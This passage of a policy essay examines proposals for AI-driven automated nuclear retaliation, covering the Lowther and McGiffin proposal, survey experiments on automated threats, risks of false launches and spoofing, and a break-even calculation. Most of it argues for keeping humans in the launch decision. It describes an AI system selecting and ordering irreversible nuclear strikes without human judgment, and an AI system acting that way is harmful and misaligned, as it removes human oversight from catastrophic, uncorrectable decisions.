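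Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place its own missiles near its adversaries' borders, hoping that the shared danger would push them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin found drawbacks in all three and added AI as a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to answer various kinds of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it.

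The proposed system would go well beyond Perimeter, as its proponents acknowledge, because "the system itself would determine the response based on its own assessment". The trigger is a bigger difference. Perimeter would act only after nuclear explosions, whereas the proposed system would act when it detected an incoming attack. It would therefore amount to launch on warning without the officers who have so far caught the false warnings.

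The reasoning also has a flaw. The authors worry about stealthy cruise missiles because sensors may miss them, but an AI that relies on those sensors would miss them too. Faster software helps when a warning arrives late, but not when there is no warning. The remedy for an undetected attack is weapons that can survive it, which is the option the authors list first.

The article is more tentative than its title. It says that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI might ease the time pressure "to a small degree", and that whether the country builds one or does something else "is not our primary concern". *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a defence by the same writers in War on the Rocks about five years later, describes the original idea as an AI-enabled command system that would "partially address" the problem. It cites China's nuclear build-up, Russia's nuclear threats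 during the war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. Those are good reasons to worry about whether American command would survive an attack, but they do not favour this remedy over mobile missiles or better communications.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, Lowther and McGiffin proposed in earnest to entrust a computer with the decision to launch, though Lin wrote in 2025 that "no serious proposal has emerged" to do so. McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the article ran in a magazine that defence officials read, and the US Air Force's Air University carried a copy on its website. Another writer took the idea seriously enough to rebut it at length in War on the Rocks, calling it "a recipe for disaster".

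On the other hand, the proposal had no design, no budget and no known backing from anyone in a position to build it. That September, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre said publicly that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back. Having the president approve the responses beforehand would not keep the decision in the president's hands, because the hard part of a launch decision is judging whether the attack is real, and the proposal would give that judgment to the machine. So Lin is right if "serious" means that a government has publicly considered the proposal, but not if it means that qualified people have argued for it.

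### Would an automated threat work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments because there are no historical cases of a country using an automated system to threaten another. They asked 800 British adults in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024 to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

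In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. Each member of the public read one threat. Each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs. The first survey said that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so the later two surveys dropped that line, which made them a harder test.

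| Compared with an ordinary nuclear threat, did an automated one... | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seem more likely to end in nuclear use if NATO defied it? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% for both |
| make people less willing to defy it? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| seem more likely to cause accidental nuclear use? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

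The MPs' answers don't fit the theory very well. Automation is supposed to work by making a threat more believable, but the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they thought an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. A nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people, so some of it could be chance.

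Making the threat explicit seems to matter more than automating it. The earlier version of the paper also reports MPs' answers to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs rated their opposition to defying Russia on a seven-point scale. Their average was 0.39 points higher for an explicit threat under Putin's control than for the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. Their estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34 per cent for the vague warning and between 38 and 39 per cent for either explicit threat.

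In the first public survey, between 42 and 47 per cent of people still supported using missiles or aircraft despite the automated nuclear system. Respondents were also told to treat it as confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would wonder whether Putin was bluffing.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that their results do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", given the added risk of nuclear war and the ethical objections. They worry that a state will do so anyway. Perimeter was meant to answer an attack on the Soviet Union, whereas an invader could use automation to keep others from helping its victim. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) makes this case to a wider audience. Its opening summary says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the MPs were only more willing to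 back down and did not find the threats more credible. States would probably be tempted to automate, but the experiments suggest that the advantage would be modest.

### Mistakes, tests and deception

The case for ruling out automated nuclear response makes five claims:

1. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch.
2. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions.
3. Enemies could deceive or disable it.
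4. Human hesitation is worth keeping.
5. Survivable weapons and human deputies can do the same job.

Automated systems have failed badly elsewhere. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The market recovered, and engineers were able to correct the aircraft's software, but a mistaken nuclear launch would leave no such chance to recover or correct the error.

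A mistaken nuclear launch can't be undone, whether a person or software orders it. If software made fewer mistakes than people, that permanence would be a reason to prefer the software. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, makes this point with driverless cars, saying he would take a Waymo over an average human driver ten times out of ten. But passengers can trust a driverless car because it has driven many millions of miles and its accidents have been counted. An automated launch system would have no such record, so a good deal of the argument depends on testing.

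Lowther and McGiffin admit that a program cannot practice nuclear war the way it practices the board game Go, which it can master by playing itself over and over. This seems a decisive objection to having a program judge incoming attacks.

This argument is less decisive for a system like Perimeter, which only has to recognise a nuclear explosion. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, so engineers know the seismic, pressure and radiation signals an explosion produces well. Natural events can imitate some of these signals. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT, producing a bright flash, a pressure wave that injured some 1,500 people, and a seismic signal. But it left no nuclear fallout, so a system that also required radiation should have ignored it, and engineers could check in advance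 how the system would handle such events.

The sensors couldn't establish whether an explosion was part of a wider attack. It might be an accident with the country's own weapon, a terrorist's bomb, or a limited strike that the government would rather not answer with its full arsenal. The second condition, a dead communications link, is supposed to rule these out. However, one explosion near the capital could both destroy the link and set off the sensors, meeting both conditions without any wider attack. This is the same kind of common-cause failure that makes two warning sensors less reassuring than they look.

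The risk that someone could trick an automated system into launching is a weaker argument for ruling it out than it first appears. As with warning sensors, only a third country hoping to provoke a war would have much reason to fake an attack. Faking the shock, pressure and radiation of a nuclear explosion at several sites would also be much harder than feeding false data to a system that launches on warning.

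An enemy planning an attack would have more reason to switch a dead hand off. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world, in which many of the players who were given a way to hack the other side's nuclear command used it. They add that keeping a system off the internet does not fully protect it, as the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz showed. Hacking is mainly a reason to doubt that a dead hand would guarantee retaliation, and its owner might not find out that it had stopped working until it was needed.

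### Hesitation and its substitutes

According to RTVI's summary of his article, Orlando argues that human doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable. Officers such as Stanislav Petrov, he says, prevented disaster by using common sense when their instructions called for something else, whereas a machine would have followed the instructions.

A supporter of automation can answer that the examples are one-sided, because every nuclear warning so far has been false and so everyone who hesitated was right. An enemy who expects survivors to hesitate before retaliating might be more willing to strike. In that case, a dead hand would help deter an attack by removing the hesitation that Orlando values.

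Most specialists would say they know of no evidence that would settle whether deterrence requires certain retaliation, but it does not seem to. Few governments that would be deterred by certain destruction would attack if the chance of it were nine in ten. An enemy can't assume, for example, that the sealed letters of instruction aboard British submarines tell their commanders not to retaliate.

Orlando accepts that the mere suspicion of an automatic response, which no conscience could hold back, could discourage an attacker. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational. But a state can create that suspicion by hinting at such a machine without building it, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz mention deliberate ambiguity as an option. If hints provide much of the deterrence, building the machine mostly adds risk.

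The remaining claim is that other arrangements make automation unnecessary. The United States has missile submarines and plans for the death of its leaders, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear policy at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that taking people out of the decision would therefore add "substantial risk for minimal benefit".

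McGuire thinks Russia built an automated system because it does not trust its people to use the weapons and its forces are less professional, while American commanders are confident that their crews would obey. He says automation "might actually be preferable" for Russia if a strike killed its leadership. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on Russian ideas about deterrence, argues that the effects of AI depend on the strategic assumptions of the state using it, so Russia may judge a design prudent even if the United States considers it reckless.

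This argument has some merit, but Perimeter is an odd example of it. A Soviet leadership that trusted nobody would hardly have left the last step to officers in a bunker. Russia also has its own missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles. Its case shows that a government can fear decapitation and still leave the decision to people.

Automated nuclear response is harder to rule out for a small nuclear state with a single ruler. A dictator who gives a deputy the power to launch nuclear weapons risks a coup by that deputy, and automation avoids the need to share that power. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders rather than software, and no public evidence shows that North Korea has built software to launch a strike. But the usual alternatives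 to automation work worst for governments like North Korea's.

Perimeter's officers received their authority only after the system had been switched on, an explosion had occurred and the leaders had stopped responding. A ruler who fears ambitious deputies could reduce the danger from them by locking the weapons until those conditions were met, while still leaving the final choice to a person.

### A break-even calculation

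Suppose that a false launch and a decapitating attack would do equal harm. A dead hand then reduces the danger only if

yearly chance of a false launch < yearly chance of a decapitating attack × share of those attacks that the system deters

The share should include only attacks that submarines, deputies and everything else would have failed to deter. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

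If a state with vulnerable weapons faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a decapitating attack each year, and a dead hand would deter half of these attacks, the system is worth having only if it causes a false launch less than once in 2,000 years. Its owners would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident that it meets this standard, by the rule used earlier for warning sensors.

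A state with submarines gives its enemies less reason to attempt a decapitation strike. If the yearly chance of one is 1 in 10,000, and the system deters only 1 in 100 of those attacks, the limit falls to one false launch in a million years.

The design matters as much as the country. Suppose that a system which is always on and fires on a sensor warning makes a false launch once in 500 years. If its owners switch it on only during grave crises, averaging one day a year, it has far less time in which to fail. Crises are also when sensors and people are under most strain, so let the daily risk be ten times higher on those days. And let one attack in ten come without any crisis, while the system is off. Finally, suppose that requiring nuclear explosions and a dead link to the leadership removes 99 per cent of the false launches that remain. Over a million years, the averages would be:

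| Design | False launches | Attacks deterred, vulnerable state | Attacks deterred, state with submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, fires on warning | 2,000 | 500 | 1 |
| On only in a crisis, fires on warning | 55 | 450 | 0.9 |
| On only in a crisis, needs explosions | 0.5 | 450 | 0.9 |

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal belongs in the top row, because a system meant to answer a surprise attack has to be on all the time. For a country with submarines, it would cause 2,000 wars for each one it prevented. Even if the inputs were wrong by a factor of a hundred, it would still cause more wars than it prevented.

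The bottom row complicates the case for a ban. On these numbers, a system with Perimeter's triggers comes out well ahead for a vulnerable state, even without officers, and roughly level for a state with submarines.

The 0.5 is the least trustworthy number in the table. It assumes that the two triggers rarely fail together, which the single explosion near a capital puts in doubt. If the true figure were a thousand times higher, the system would cause more wars than it prevented, even for the vulnerable state. Officers who caught nine errors in ten would reduce that figure to about 50 while weakening deterrence only slightly. Keeping a human at the end of the chain therefore limits the harm if the estimate is wrong, and this estimate is unlikely to be reliable.

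The calculation also leaves out what happens when deterrence fails. By then the attack has already happened, and the machine kills millions more people without saving its own country. If retaliation adds half as much harm as the original war, the system must deter more than a third of the decapitating attacks that would otherwise happen before it reduces total harm to the world, even if it never fires by mistake. A government that ignores deaths on the other side would reach a different conclusion.

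The rival may also change its behavior. If a dead hand makes its owner bolder, as in the invasion of Estonia that Schwartz and Horowitz imagined, it could cause more of the crises in which it is switched on.

### Does a rule help if nobody can check it?

Some people think a ban would forbid something no leader wants to do. AI Frontiers criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglecting more realistic threats. Pranay Vaddi, who appeared with McGuire on ChinaTalk, says that a government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, and that the American system has always been built around a president's political judgement. McGuire recalls that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make the decision to launch, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let it.

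Although leaders generally dislike giving up control, the Soviet Union came close to full automation, North Korea has at least written the word "automatically" into its nuclear law, and the experiments give an aggressive leader a reason to be interested. A rule against automation is also easier to agree on while nobody wants to break it. If software already handled most steps of a nuclear response, a frightened government in a crisis might need only a small technical change to remove the last human step. A rule made in advance would give officials grounds to refuse and legislators grounds to withhold the money. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023, which did not pass, would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

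A useful ban would have to cover retaliation as well as first use, and define how specific a human order must be. McGuire wants a firm line around the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but says that once they "start flying either way, all bets are off", and that AI might by then be making further launch decisions. A rule limited to first use would permit a dead hand, which acts only after the other side has attacked. Vaddi warns that a president might approve a general plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike their own targets.

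Lin doubts that inspectors could tell what a program is for, and therefore thinks agreements limiting AI in nuclear forces are unlikely. The absence of a dead hand would be particularly hard to verify. Even if an inspector visited the bunker and watched the duty officers turn their keys, the state could install software that bypasses them the following week.

States would gain less from secretly violating a ban than they do from secretly violating most arms treaties, though. A dead hand can't deter enemies who don't know about it, so a state that wanted one for deterrence would have to reveal the violation. The exception is a state that wants a dead hand to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union apparently did with Perimeter. Such a state could probably violate a ban undetected.

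The other side also would not need to respond in kind. A government may feel that it has to match a rival's secret missile build-up, but copying a rival's secretly automated retaliation would bring it no protection. McGuire jokes that nobody in Moscow was worrying about a "dead hand gap". According to RTVI, Orlando also thinks that a state would gain no security from letting AI decide, and that governments should urgently pursue a ban even though nobody can guarantee compliance.

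A national ban on automated nuclear response is worth having even without a treaty, at least for a country with survivable weapons. The country's own auditors could check compliance, for instance during a fail-safe review, but rivals would have to take the results largely on trust. The government could make the results a little easier to trust by explaining in general terms how people would take over if its leaders were killed, without revealing their identities or locations, which would give an attacker a list of targets.
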